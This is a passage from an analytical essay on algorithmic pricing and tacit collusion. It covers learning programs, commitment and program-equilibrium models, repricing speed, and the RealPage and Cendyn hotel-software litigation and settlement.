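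The German rule is looser, since a station can respond to a price cut within minutes. It also leaves stations less to work out for themselves, because the law sets the hour, whereas stations in Perth took years of experiments to agree on Thursday.

### Sellers that take turns

Staggered timing can also support high prices. In Maskin and Tirole's model, two sellers take turns setting prices, and each price stays fixed for two rounds. A seller reacts only to its rival's current price, so it cannot use a strategy such as Friedman's, which depends on remembering past deviations.

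Suppose the sellers can choose whole-number prices from 0 to 6, costs are zero, and buyers purchase 6 − p units from the cheaper seller. Total profit is then 5 at a price of 1, 8 at a price of 2 and 9 at the monopoly price of 3. In a version of Maskin and Tirole's own example, each seller follows these rules:

- If the rival charges 3 or more, or gives the product away, charge 3.
- If the rival charges 2, charge 1.
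- If the rival charges 1, sometimes match it and sometimes go back up to 3.

When both sellers charge 3, each earns 4.5 a round. A seller that undercuts to 2 earns 8 for one round, then nothing in the next, when its rival drops to 1. If it then goes back up to 3, it earns nothing for one more round, until the rival follows. Compared with staying at 3, it earns 3.5 more in the first round and 4.5 less in each of the next two. By our calculation, neither seller can gain by breaking these rules if the discount factor is at least 5/9.

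The punishment works because the undercutter cannot change its price while its rival responds. Taking turns makes a stable high price possible but does not guarantee it, because the same game also has equilibria in which prices go through Edgeworth cycles and never settle.

Timo Klein tested Q-learning programs in this kind of market in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021). With few prices to choose from, the programs often learned to hold a constant price above the competitive one. With more prices, they increasingly ended up in price cycles, but their average profits were still above the competitive level. A price list short enough to make undercutting costly seems to matter here, as it did when sellers set prices at the same time.

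### Programs that update at random times

Few online shops take turns or reset their prices together. A program might update a price when stock runs low or traffic rises sharply, at times its rivals can't predict. Conjeaud and colleagues modelled this in August 2026 by giving each of two Q-learning programs its own random clock. Whenever one program updates, the other updates at the same moment with probability q. They always update together if q is 1, as in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, and almost never do if q is 0.

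The researchers first tested programs without memory, which chose from 20 prices and kept exploring at a constant rate. They earned high profits only when q was high. With independent clocks, the programs' profits were close to the competitive level.

This is good evidence for spontaneous coupling, which requires both programs to return to high prices at almost the same time. When the programs update separately, one that switches to the high price while its rival still charges the low one earns little and learns that high prices are unprofitable. In one run, Conjeaud and colleagues let two programs with only a high and a low price update together 100,000 times, then made them update separately. The programs had regularly returned to the high price before the change. Afterward they failed to do so, and soon both charged the low price most of the time.

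The results were more complicated for programs that could respond to their rival's prices. In one version, each program saw its rival's current price. In the other, it saw only the average price its rival had charged since the program's own last update. Each program chose from 15 prices and updated about a million times.

Programs that saw the current price still earned very high profits with independent clocks, and they still responded to price cuts by cutting their own prices, then returning to high ones. Programs that saw only the average price responded the same way when they all changed prices at the same time. With independent clocks, however, the researchers found hardly any such responses, and profits were barely higher than those of programs that picked prices at random.

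Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that random timing protects buyers when programs have only aggregated information, but the second half of their result supports a weaker conclusion. Random pricing earns about 40% of the extra profit available from full collusion, so programs that do barely better have learned neither to collude nor to compete, and buyers still pay well over the competitive price. Only the programs without memory came close to competing.

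The responses to price cuts are also open to the objection raised against the earlier simulations, that prices may return to their old level after any disturbance. The researchers' comparison of trained and untrained programs shows that training produced a regular pattern, but they did not calculate whether a rival could have profited from a better plan for undercutting. The study is also fairly small, with ten runs for each value of q.

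### When timing helps collusion and when it breaks it

A rule that fixes prices for a day does almost nothing to stop patient sellers from colluding. Two identical price-setting sellers can collude if their discount factor is at least 0.5. If the interest rate is r per year, undercutting is therefore profitable only if the rival takes longer than ln 2/r years to respond, which is almost seven years at an interest rate of 10%. If the rule also helps sellers watch each other or raise prices together, that help is likely to outweigh its small deterrent effect.

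A delay does more to undermine collusion when sellers are short-sighted, or when buyers can stock up before the rival responds. A single large order placed during the delay may be worth more to a seller than months of cooperation.

A common reset time helps sellers that already aim for higher prices but avoid the risk of raising theirs first. It also helps simple learning programs, which return to high prices together only if their mistakes coincide. Staggered timing removes the second advantage, but it doesn't stop sellers from punishing a rival whose current price they can see. When sellers take turns, it can even make punishment easier.

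Limiting the number of price changes also slows learning for programs that learn from live sales. At one price a day, Frick's neural-network programs would have needed 137 years to reach high prices, and Q-learning programs would need more than a thousand. Under a rule like FuelWatch, programs could hardly discover collusion by trial and error in the market. They would have to learn it from a simulation or past data, or people would have to do the experimenting, as they did at the stations in Perth.

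## Committing to a pricing rule that rivals can predict

A seller can also restrict itself by promising to match any lower price, or by handing its pricing to a program that follows a fixed formula. Either way, it gives up some freedom to set prices case by case, and rivals that know the rule can work out how it will respond to them.

Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one buyer, who will pay up to 10. The buyer chooses the cheaper seller, or picks at random if the prices are equal. If both charge 10, each has an expected profit of 5. A seller that cuts its price to 9 while its rival stays at 10 makes the sale and earns 9. But if the rival must match the cut, the seller still has only a half chance of making the sale, and its expected profit falls to 4.5. Price matching therefore removes the incentive to cut prices, and the buyer pays 10, even though the policy sounds good for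 the buyer.

In the repeated-game condition, this promise cuts the deviation profit below the collusive profit, so even a seller that cares nothing about the future keeps its price high. If both sellers have promised to match, posting 10 is never worse than posting less, whatever the other posts. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) cites work from 1986 showing that such clauses make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for all sellers. A promise from only one seller may not be enough, because that seller can still undercut a rival that has not promised to follow.

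The match also has to be nearly automatic. If the buyer remembers to ask for it only 80% of the time and otherwise goes to the cheaper seller, a seller that cuts its price to 9 earns 5.4, so the cut is worth making. Software that monitors rivals' prices and follows them avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the buyer to ask. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) cites laboratory experiments by Deck and Wilson in which people using automated price matching earned more than people who set prices by hand.

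### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets a commitment depend on the rival's code instead of its price. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's text before choosing an action, and the game takes place only once. In our market, both sellers could submit a program that charges 10 if the rival's program is identical to it and 0 otherwise. Both then charge 10, and each seller expects to earn 5. A seller that submits anything else faces a rival charging 0 and earns nothing.

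A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz proves that the same method can support a wide range of outcomes in any game. The players must be able to reach the outcome by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and each must get at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. The players don't need to be patient or to play the game more than once.

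In Tennenholtz's example, programmers decide whether to let others use their disk space. Everyone in the group gains if they all share, and nobody outside it loses, but the same few lines of code would also let sellers fix prices.

The assumptions are demanding because each program has to see the rival's complete text, and the owners can't change their programs after that. The test also compares the programs' text rather than their behaviour, so an extra space would set off the punishment. Programs could simulate each other instead, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that they cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes without a shared source of random numbers.

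Kalai and colleagues extend the idea to commitment devices of any kind, such as a lawyer, a contract or a newspaper advertisement. Some promises contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each device to respond to the rival's device, not to the rival's final action. For example, each shop could promise to charge $50 less than the price printed in the other's advertisement, so if both print $500, both sell at $450.

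Each player must therefore be able to use its device to observe which device the other has chosen. Players may also decline to commit. Under these rules, Kalai and colleagues prove a commitment folk theorem, which states that for any two-player game, there is a set of devices whose equilibria include every outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. These outcomes include lotteries that the players run together.

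*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the paper, shows what the lotteries add. Two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two entrants earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Without commitments, both enter. With Tennenholtz's programs, which randomize independently, each firm can expect at most 2.78. A joint lottery that picks a single entrant gives each an expected 5. Each firm submits a number between 0 and 1, and the part of their sum after the decimal point determines which one enters, so neither can rig the draw.

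"Efficiency" here means efficiency for the two firms, whose total profit rises from 2 to 10. Their customers always face a monopolist instead of two competitors. Cartels that take turns winning contracts do much the same thing.

### Rivals that decode an algorithm

These theorems show that commitments can support high prices, but competitive prices remain an equilibrium too. *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) models firms that commit to algorithms for a time, can discover each other's algorithms, and occasionally get a chance to revise their own. Within certain parameter ranges, every equilibrium of this model leads to joint profits close to a monopolist's in the long run.

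Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, work through a version with two prices that makes the reason easier to see. Each seller earns 2 per customer if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose revisions are so rare that a seller thinks mainly about its profit against the rival's current program:

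1. Seller A always charges the high price. Seller B adopts a program that always charges the low price, and earns 3.
2. When A can revise, the best it can do is earn 1 by charging the low price as well. It can do this with a program that always charges the low price or with one that matches B. Matching costs nothing extra and gives B a reason to raise its price later, so A chooses matching.
3. B reads A's program and finds that A will follow it up as well as down. B can now earn 2 at the high price. It also chooses a matching program, because one that always charged the high price would invite A to undercut.
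4. Both sellers now match each other at the high price, and neither wants to change.

Permanent low prices are therefore unstable, since either seller can switch to matching at no cost and wait for the other to respond.

The weakness of this argument is that sellers must revise their programs very rarely. Lamba and Zhuk measure this with an effective discount factor, μ/(μ + r), where μ is the number of revisions a year and r is the yearly interest rate. In their calculations, the high price is the only outcome when this factor is 0.4, but many outcomes are possible when it is 0.85. At an interest rate of 5%, even a factor of 0.5 means a seller revises its program once in 20 years. A more realistic five revisions a year gives a factor of 0.99.

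Lamba and Zhuk recover a similar result for frequent revisions by assuming that sellers respond only to the rival's current program, not to the whole history of programs. If many prices are possible and price cycles are set aside, each seller then earns at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns about the monopoly profit or more. They defend the assumption by arguing that other equilibria require sellers to hold very specific beliefs about long, irregular sequences of programs. In one sequence they construct, a program that always charges the low price appears 13 times in a row. Sellers seem unlikely to coordinate on such a sequence, but the result still requires each seller to know exactly which program its rival is running.

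### Repricing faster than a rival

Brown and MacKay need a much weaker assumption. In their main model, one seller can change its price more often than the other. The faster seller only has to see the slower seller's current price, and the slower seller has to anticipate how its rival will react.

Suppose two shops with no costs sell similar products, and each sells 28 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (its rival's price) units. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 7. Now suppose one shop sets its price for the week and the other can respond almost immediately. For every 3 the slow shop adds to its price, the fast shop's best reply goes up by 1. The slow shop therefore loses fewer sales by raising its price than it would if its rival's price stayed the same. We calculated the results below.

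| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 7 | 7 | 147 | 147 |
| One shop responds | 8 | 7.33 | 149.3 | 161.3 |
| Joint monopoly | 14 | 14 | 196 | 196 |

The fast shop always charges whatever earns it the most at that moment, and neither shop punishes the other, yet buyers pay more for both products. These higher prices are still much closer to the competitive level than to the monopoly level.

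The slow shop also gains from its limitation. If it bought software as fast as its rival's, both would go back to charging 7, and the slow shop's profit would fall from 149.3 to 147. Brown and MacKay find that sellers who can choose their speed choose different speeds for this reason.

Their evidence comes from hourly prices for allergy medicines at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fast ones made 13% and 34% more price changes than usual to the same product over the next three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

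The model predicts this pattern, but the prices could differ for other reasons. Brown and MacKay checked whether shipping and distribution costs explained the gap and found that they were not the main cause. They acknowledge that the slower retailers might have customers willing to pay more. The fast retailers also took two or three days to respond, which weakens the effect. If the fast shop in our example needed three of the seven days to respond, the slow shop would charge about 7.5 instead of 8.

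Brown and MacKay fitted a simulation to these retailers. They estimate that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus by 4%, compared with a market where all the retailers set prices at the same time. These figures depend on the model being right, because nobody observed the same retailers with equal technology.

Prices can rise further if both sellers commit to formulas that respond to each other's prices. Brown and MacKay show that simple linear formulas can support even the monopoly price. In our example, matching the rival's price one for one is enough. A seller that expects its rival to copy every change will choose the price that is best when both charge the same, which is 14.

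A badly chosen formula can also ruin both sellers' prices. Brown and MacKay mention a book about flies that two sellers listed on Amazon. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price eventually reached nearly $24 million. At that rate, a price of $100 would reach $24 million in about 52 rounds.

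### High prices without threats

In Brown and MacKay's model, the fast seller already knows its best reply. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a seller that has to learn it. This seller moves first by deploying a no-regret program, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have. A second seller then enters and looks for a profitable way to price against that program.

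The second seller can do well while ignoring the learner's prices. If the buyer will again pay up to 10 and the second seller picks a random price between 0 and 10 in every round, a learner that charges p makes the sale with probability 1 − p/10 and earns p × (1 − p/10) on average. The learner earns the most, 2.5 per round, by charging 5, so it has no reason to go lower. The second seller makes the other half of the sales at an average price of 2.5, earning 1.25 per round. By our calculation, buyers pay 3.75 on average, whereas ordinary competition would push the price almost to zero.

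A better choice of random prices raises this a lot. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the best choice numerically for lists of up to 200 prices. When their result is scaled to our example, each seller earns about 3.7 per round and buyers pay about 7.4.

We can reproduce these figures for a very fine price grid. The second seller never charges less than 3.7, and the chance that it charges more than p is 3.7/p. The learner therefore earns p × 3.7/p = 3.7 on average at any price from 3.7 to just below 10. A tiny change to the second seller's probabilities makes the top of this range slightly more profitable for the learner, so the learner settles there. The second seller undercuts it in about 63% of rounds, and the learner sells at almost 10 in the rest.

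The second seller could win every sale for a while by always charging 9. But the learner would soon find it profitable to charge slightly less, and the second seller would lose its customers.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that these high prices are neither collusion, in the sense discussed earlier, nor a failure to optimise. The second seller's prices don't depend on anything the learner does, so that seller cannot punish the learner, and the learner is only pursuing its own profit. If the learner also meets the stricter standard of no swap regret, essentially the one Onger and Foscari used for market makers, neither seller could do noticeably better in the long run with any other algorithm. This remains true if they choose their algorithms at the same time.

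Neither program contains an explicit threat, but the learner's ordinary response to competition still deters undercutting. The second seller keeps its prices up because it expects the learner to follow any price cut, just as a seller does when its rival has promised to match its prices.

If both sellers use programs with no swap regret, prices become competitive. But if one seller instead draws its prices from a well-chosen fixed distribution, prices can stay above the competitive level, and both sellers profit. Proposals to allow only programs with no swap regret therefore depend on every seller using one.

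The general theorem is weaker than the 7.4 figure may suggest. For any second seller that earns at least as much as it would by pricing randomly, the theorem guarantees only that buyers pay at least 1.25 on average when the price grid is fine. This is well above the competitive price but far below the monopoly price of 10. The model also assumes two sellers, a learner that sees its rival's prices, and buyers who purchase the same amount at any price up to the maximum. Xu finds a related effect in *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*. When two firms start with fixed rules and one switches to a learning algorithm, both firms' prices rise or stay the same.

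### Safe for the principals

People sometimes propose commitments of this kind to prevent waste. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, considers principals, such as companies, whose representatives play a game for them. Even if the principals don't know how their representatives will play, they can look for new instructions that limit the representatives' options and leave every principal at least as well off, whatever the representatives would have done under the old instructions. Such a change is called a safe Pareto improvement because the principals don't need to estimate how likely each outcome is to know that it won't leave any of them worse off.

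*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes renegotiation, a way to build a safe Pareto improvement. The programs first work out what they would have done by default. If both include the renegotiation step and another outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for neither, they switch to it. For example, two companies whose programs would otherwise have led them into a lawsuit could settle and save the legal fees.

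Suppose there is a 30% chance that the sellers' programs in our market will end up in a price war and both charge 0. Otherwise, both charge 10. The sellers add an instruction to charge 10 whenever the programs would have charged 0. Neither seller can lose from this, and each gains 1.5 on average. The buyer loses 3 on average, which is the entire benefit the buyer could expect from the market.

The sellers can also treat ordinary undercutting as wasted profit. If the default prices are 9 and 10, the cheaper seller earns 9 and the other earns nothing. They could instead both charge 10 and let the first seller have the sale 95% of the time, which gives them 9.5 and 0.5 on average. Both sellers gain, and the buyer again loses, paying 10 instead of 9.

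The guarantee covers only the principals, which excludes the buyer. If the buyer counted as a principal, no price increase here would qualify, because the buyer purchases one unit either way and loses whatever the sellers gain from a higher price. The lawsuit settlement would still qualify as long as nobody outside the dispute was worse off.

### Hidden and revisable commitments

Companies rarely publish their pricing code, and they can usually change it without telling anyone. Calvano and colleagues raise this objection to Salcedo in the working paper *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, because Salcedo's result depends on each algorithm being able to "decode" the others from time to time while the others stay unchanged. According to Kalai and colleagues, Katz and Shapiro had already argued in 1985 that delegation does not really change a game's equilibrium if rivals cannot observe it.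 A seller could publicly appoint an agent who matches prices and privately tell the agent to undercut, and a sensible rival would expect this.

Kalai and colleagues also cite a 1997 reply in which Fershtman and Kalai showed that even unobserved delegation can drastically change payoffs under a stricter definition of equilibrium. In practice, sellers can often learn a rival's rule without reading its code. A shop can raise its price for a few hours and see whether its rival follows. This would make it easy to discover a simple matching rule, but not a program that reacts only to the exact text of another program.

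Secrecy therefore weakens the argument from program equilibrium the most. It also weakens Salcedo's argument and Lamba and Zhuk's, though less if sellers use simple rules. It hardly affects Brown and MacKay's, since anyone who checks a website every hour can see that its prices change only on Sundays.

Revisions are a problem mainly when a seller wants to break its commitment. A slow retailer could buy faster software, but Brown and MacKay argue that it would probably also have to reorganise its business, and in their model it may be better off staying slow. A shop that refuses to honour an advertised price match may face angry customers or legal trouble. A secret algorithm has neither protection, so rivals have less reason to rely on it.

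Sellers also have some control over whether their pricing rules stay secret. A seller that profits from being predictable has a reason to make its rule known, as shops do when they advertise price matching. Sellers that license the same pricing program may already know much of each other's rules.

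## Shared pricing software that limits its users' choices

Sellers that license the same pricing program don't need to work out each other's pricing rules, because one vendor writes the rules for all of them. The vendor may also hold every seller's private data and decide how easily each seller can depart from a recommended price. Tenants and hotel guests in the United States have sued over such programs, arguing that the programs let competitors raise prices together without speaking to each other.

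### How one vendor can align two landlords

Suppose two landlords with no costs face the same demand as the two shops in the repricing example, so the competitive rent is 7 and the joint monopoly rent is 14. If only one landlord raises its rent by 1, it loses three tenants. If both do, each loses only one, because moving next door no longer saves a tenant any money.

A program that recommends rents has to estimate how many tenants an increase will drive away. If it estimates three, it recommends a rent of 7 to both landlords, but if it estimates one, it recommends 14. The program can recommend the higher rent even if the vendor doesn't intend it. If it always changes both rents together, its data will show each landlord losing one tenant per increase, and it may wrongly use that figure for a landlord acting alone.

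Each landlord still has a reason to ignore the advice. By our calculation, one that charges 9.33 while its rival stays at 14 raises its profit from 196 to 261. The vendor can make this less likely by applying recommended rents automatically, or by requiring managers to ask permission to change them. It can also set a floor on its recommendations based on what rivals charge. If the floor is 5% below the rival's rent, the program won't recommend less than 13.3, and a landlord that charges 13.3 gains only 18 instead of 65.

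A floor does more damage when the limit on increases is looser. Suppose the right rent in a neighbourhood rises from $2,000 to $2,200 in a boom and then drops back. A program with no effective ceiling moves every building to $2,200 at once. A floor 5% below the neighbours' current rents then stops the first round of cuts at $2,090, so rents don't reach $2,000 until the second round. If the right rent fell by 20%, the cuts would take five rounds. Tenants would overpay in the meantime, even if the program's estimate of demand were perfect.

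### What the Justice Department alleged

RealPage is the largest American provider of software that sets rents for apartment buildings. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and later added six large landlords to the case. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) summarises the allegations and explains the settlement RealPage accepted in November 2025.

Two of RealPage's programs, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM), drew on competing landlords' private records. These included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, which the programs pulled from the software landlords use to run their buildings. A third program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), used data that landlords entered by hand, some of it also private.

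The Department also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the programs' ordinary calculations and tended to push rents up. One guardrail kept recommended rents from falling below a floor derived from competitors' rents, though they could exceed the matching ceiling. Another raised the recommended rent once a type of apartment reached its target occupancy. RealPage could also change a building's target occupancy, and a lower target means a higher recommended rent.

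RealPage says landlords may follow, modify or ignore its recommendations. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, describe the program's main screen as "reducing the action space" to two buttons, one to accept the rents and one to review them. They cite a report that managers accept 80% to 90% of recommendations. Landlords can still charge any rent, so the action space isn't strictly smaller, but a manager with hundreds of apartments to price has good reason to accept the recommended rents.

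Users would also accept most recommendations if the advice were simply good, so the high acceptance rate doesn't show on its own that anyone felt constrained. The prosecutors' most striking example doesn't show this either. According to ProPublica, they said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. Without comparable buildings that didn't use the software, we don't know how much of the increase it caused.

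### What the settlement changed

The settlement deals with both the data and the limits on landlords' choices.

| Feature | Practice at issue | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Data for recommending a rent | Competitors' current private data | The landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Data for training the models | Competitors' private data | Private data at least 12 months old and not from active leases, with almost no rents |
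| Floor and ceiling | A hard floor and a soft ceiling | Equal room above and below, in a percentage the landlord chooses |
| Automatic acceptance | One vendor's settings for many landlords | Each landlord chooses its own settings |
| Overrides | Obstacles to rejecting a recommendation | RealPage may not obstruct overrides, or require or reward acceptance |
| User meetings | Talk of pricing strategies and private market data | RealPage may not host or encourage such talk |

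One exception lets a building with less than two years of records use data from another owner's building, but only if that building is in a different metropolitan area and the first building's owner has nothing comparable. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the terms last for up to seven. RealPage agreed to follow the terms while a court considered whether to approve the settlement. Newsday reported that the company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

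The rule on floors and ceilings removes the lopsidedness in the $2,000 example. It doesn't guarantee large price cuts, since a landlord could still choose narrow limits in both directions, but it stops the vendor from choosing the limits for everyone.

Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called the settlement a sham because sellers can also fix prices using public data. According to Common Dreams, RealPage told reporters that the terms "bless the legality" of product changes it had already made or planned. Both are partly right. The company had begun letting customers remove private data the year before, but a promise enforceable in court constrains RealPage more than a setting it could reverse.

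The main gap may be the exception for rents in training data. RealPage may still use old renewal offers from many landlords to train a model that predicts how likely tenants are to renew at a given rent. If neighbouring buildings raised their rents at the same time, those tenants had few cheaper places to go, so they will look less sensitive to rent than they would be if only one landlord raised it. A model trained on those offers could repeat the mistake of using one lost tenant instead of three, and making the data a year older wouldn't correct it. We don't know whether RealPage's model makes this mistake.

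### Better forecasts or joint pricing?

A program that forecasts the market well should sometimes lower rents. Calder-Wang and Kim use this prediction to distinguish good forecasting from coordination. They collected by hand the dates when management companies adopted pricing software, then matched them to yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, the data covered about 37,000 buildings, a quarter of which used the software.

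During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software charged less than similar buildings without it and filled more apartments. In the recovery, they charged more than those buildings and had more vacancies. The recession cuts are good evidence that the software responds to demand, because landlords who were only coordinating would not have cut rents faster than everyone else. The later increases are harder to interpret, because both better forecasting and coordination would produce them.

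Calder-Wang and Kim therefore looked at how many of a building's neighbours used the same pricing program. Where more neighbours used it, buildings with the program charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. If the software were only correcting slow pricing, wider adoption should have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction. Nearby use of the other company's program made no significant difference. Still, buildings in neighbourhoods with more users might have had higher costs, which would also raise rents and reduce occupancy.

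To deal with costs, they modelled how renters in ten cities choose among apartments. They estimated that a typical building would lose about 3.3% of its tenants if it alone raised its rent by 1%, but that the buildings in the data would lose only 1.3% if they all did so together. They then tested whether the rents fit better with each owner maximising its own profit or with all users of the same program maximising their joint profit. Before RealPage bought LRO from a rival company in December 2017, joint profit maximisation fit better both among YieldStar users and among LRO users. They found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups.

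They estimate that joint pricing added an average of about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019. Across the 4.2 million apartments using the software, that is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion a year, which doesn't match its own monthly figure. If all of RealPage's customers had priced jointly after the merger, the estimated increase per apartment would have been $53 a month.

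The White House published a higher estimate of the cost, $70 a month per apartment and $3.8 billion in total for 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis*. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates only the effect of coordination, leaving out any benefit from better forecasting, so its figures don't measure the software's overall effect on rents.

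The LRO result is the most interesting because LRO relied less on competitors' private data than YieldStar did. If LRO's users did price jointly, a shared method of calculating rents may be enough to align landlords' pricing, and a remedy aimed mainly at pooled data would miss part of the problem. The test may instead reflect something else that each program's users have in common. Calder-Wang and Kim repeated the test treating each management company as a single owner and got the same result, which makes this second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

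They also acknowledge that the test shows which of two models fits better, not that either is true, and that it can't show how joint pricing came about. They suggest that someone may have coded it into the program, or that the program may have underestimated tenants' sensitivity to rent. The data also end before RealPage launched AIRM in 2020, so the newest program in the government's case isn't in them.

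Even companies that pool private data are not necessarily colluding. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that landlords who know more about demand may charge different rents while still competing. They propose a way to distinguish rents that better information could explain from rents that would require the threat of punishment. In a PYMNTS article, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that apartment landlords have little to gain from coordinating. When buildings are nearly full, a landlord that raises its rent loses few tenants to rivals, because the rivals have few empty apartments.

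### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US federal law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so competitors who independently arrive at high prices have not broken it. Hotel guests suing over shared pricing software usually allege a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub and the hotels are the spokes. They also have to show an agreement among the hotels themselves, known as the rim.

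Two federal appeals courts have ruled on hotel software from Cendyn, which in 2019 bought Rainmaker, LRO's former owner. The Ninth Circuit ruled against guests of Las Vegas Strip hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels to continue their case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* The table compares what the two groups alleged.

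| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling of hotels' private data | No allegation | Yes |
| Agreement among the hotels | Guests dropped this claim on appeal | The central claim |
| Recommendations accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Automatic use of recommended prices | An optional "autopilot" | Yes |
| Overrides | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode |
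| Period in which hotels adopted the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |

The first two rows of the table distinguish the cases, while the acceptance rate and the need for permission do not. The Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim of an agreement among the hotels, so the Ninth Circuit had to decide only whether each hotel's own licence for the software restrained trade. It held that the licences did not, because each hotel remained free to set its own prices and had as much reason to compete as before.

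The judges noted that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information, and they did not decide whether a hotel could lawfully give a vendor binding control over its prices.

The Atlantic City guests alleged a much closer arrangement, in which the hotels continuously fed current prices and occupancy into the software, knowing that their rivals did the same, and received recommendations based on everyone's data. Hotels were supposed to override a price only in "extreme circumstances". A Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell 8% while their room revenue rose 22%.

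The Third Circuit found this enough to suggest a conspiracy. It stressed that casino-hotels earn money from guests who gamble, so they have more reason than ordinary hotels to fill empty rooms. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" for the hotels' failure to cut prices.

That seems too strong. The hotels might have decided they had been selling rooms too cheaply. According to the judges' footnote, gambling fell from about 72% of total revenue in 2017 to 55% in 2019. If those figures are comparable, the hotels had less reason than before to use cheap rooms to attract gamblers. But the guests did not have to rule out every innocent explanation at this stage. The judges took the allegations as true and stressed that they were drawing no conclusions about how the software works.

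Lawyers disagree about how far apart the two courts are. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the second ruling as a break from the first. Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus forming, in which claims of an agreement among users can survive only if guests allege that the software pooled private data. Holland & Knight's reading fits the opinions better. Both cases concern the same family of products, so evidence about how Cendyn actually used hotels' data could matter more than either ruling.

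### The case for shared software

The Ninth Circuit gives the clearest defence of the hotels. If several hotels hire the same market research firm and learn that gamblers like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a later check-out, but each still competes with the others for guests. A rule against using the same adviser as a competitor would force some hotels to use a worse adviser or none. The court also notes that a hotel that raises its prices and accepts a few more empty rooms may simply be maximising profit.

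The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the Atlantic City hotels, asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formula would also be breaking the law. The Third Circuit took the concern seriously but replied that a spreadsheet doesn't collect competitors' secrets. It borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If it is illegal for a man named Bob to collect every seller's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, it is probably illegal for an algorithm to do so too.

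The comparison to Bob is a good test for pooled data but helps less with the other features. Nothing stops Bob from selling each landlord the same advice based on public listings, and if he misjudged their demand, the landlords could still end up at 14 instead of 7.

Vendors also have a commercial reason not to recommend cartel prices. The economist Joseph Harrington argues that high recommendations could put customers off. In our two-landlord example, a landlord that doesn't use the software and undercuts a rival charging 14 earns 261, while one that follows the recommendation earns 196. Calder-Wang and Kim answer that a vendor with many customers could keep them by pointing to the higher rents they all collect. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the market the vendor already serves.

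The software might even make collusion harder. The Third Circuit's opinion cites work by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker showing that better forecasts increase each seller's temptation to undercut the others when customers are willing to pay a lot. But this finding applies to sellers that remain free to act on the forecast, so it is less reassuring if the same program also discourages price cuts.

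### New laws in California and New York

Both states passed laws on shared pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers every industry. It applies to any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting the price the method recommends.

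The ban on coercion goes further than federal law because it doesn't require an agreement among competitors, so a vendor could break it by pressuring a single seller. The law doesn't define "coerce", so courts will have to decide whether scoring hotels on their overrides counts. The law also makes lawsuits under California's antitrust law easier to bring, since plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that sellers acted independently.

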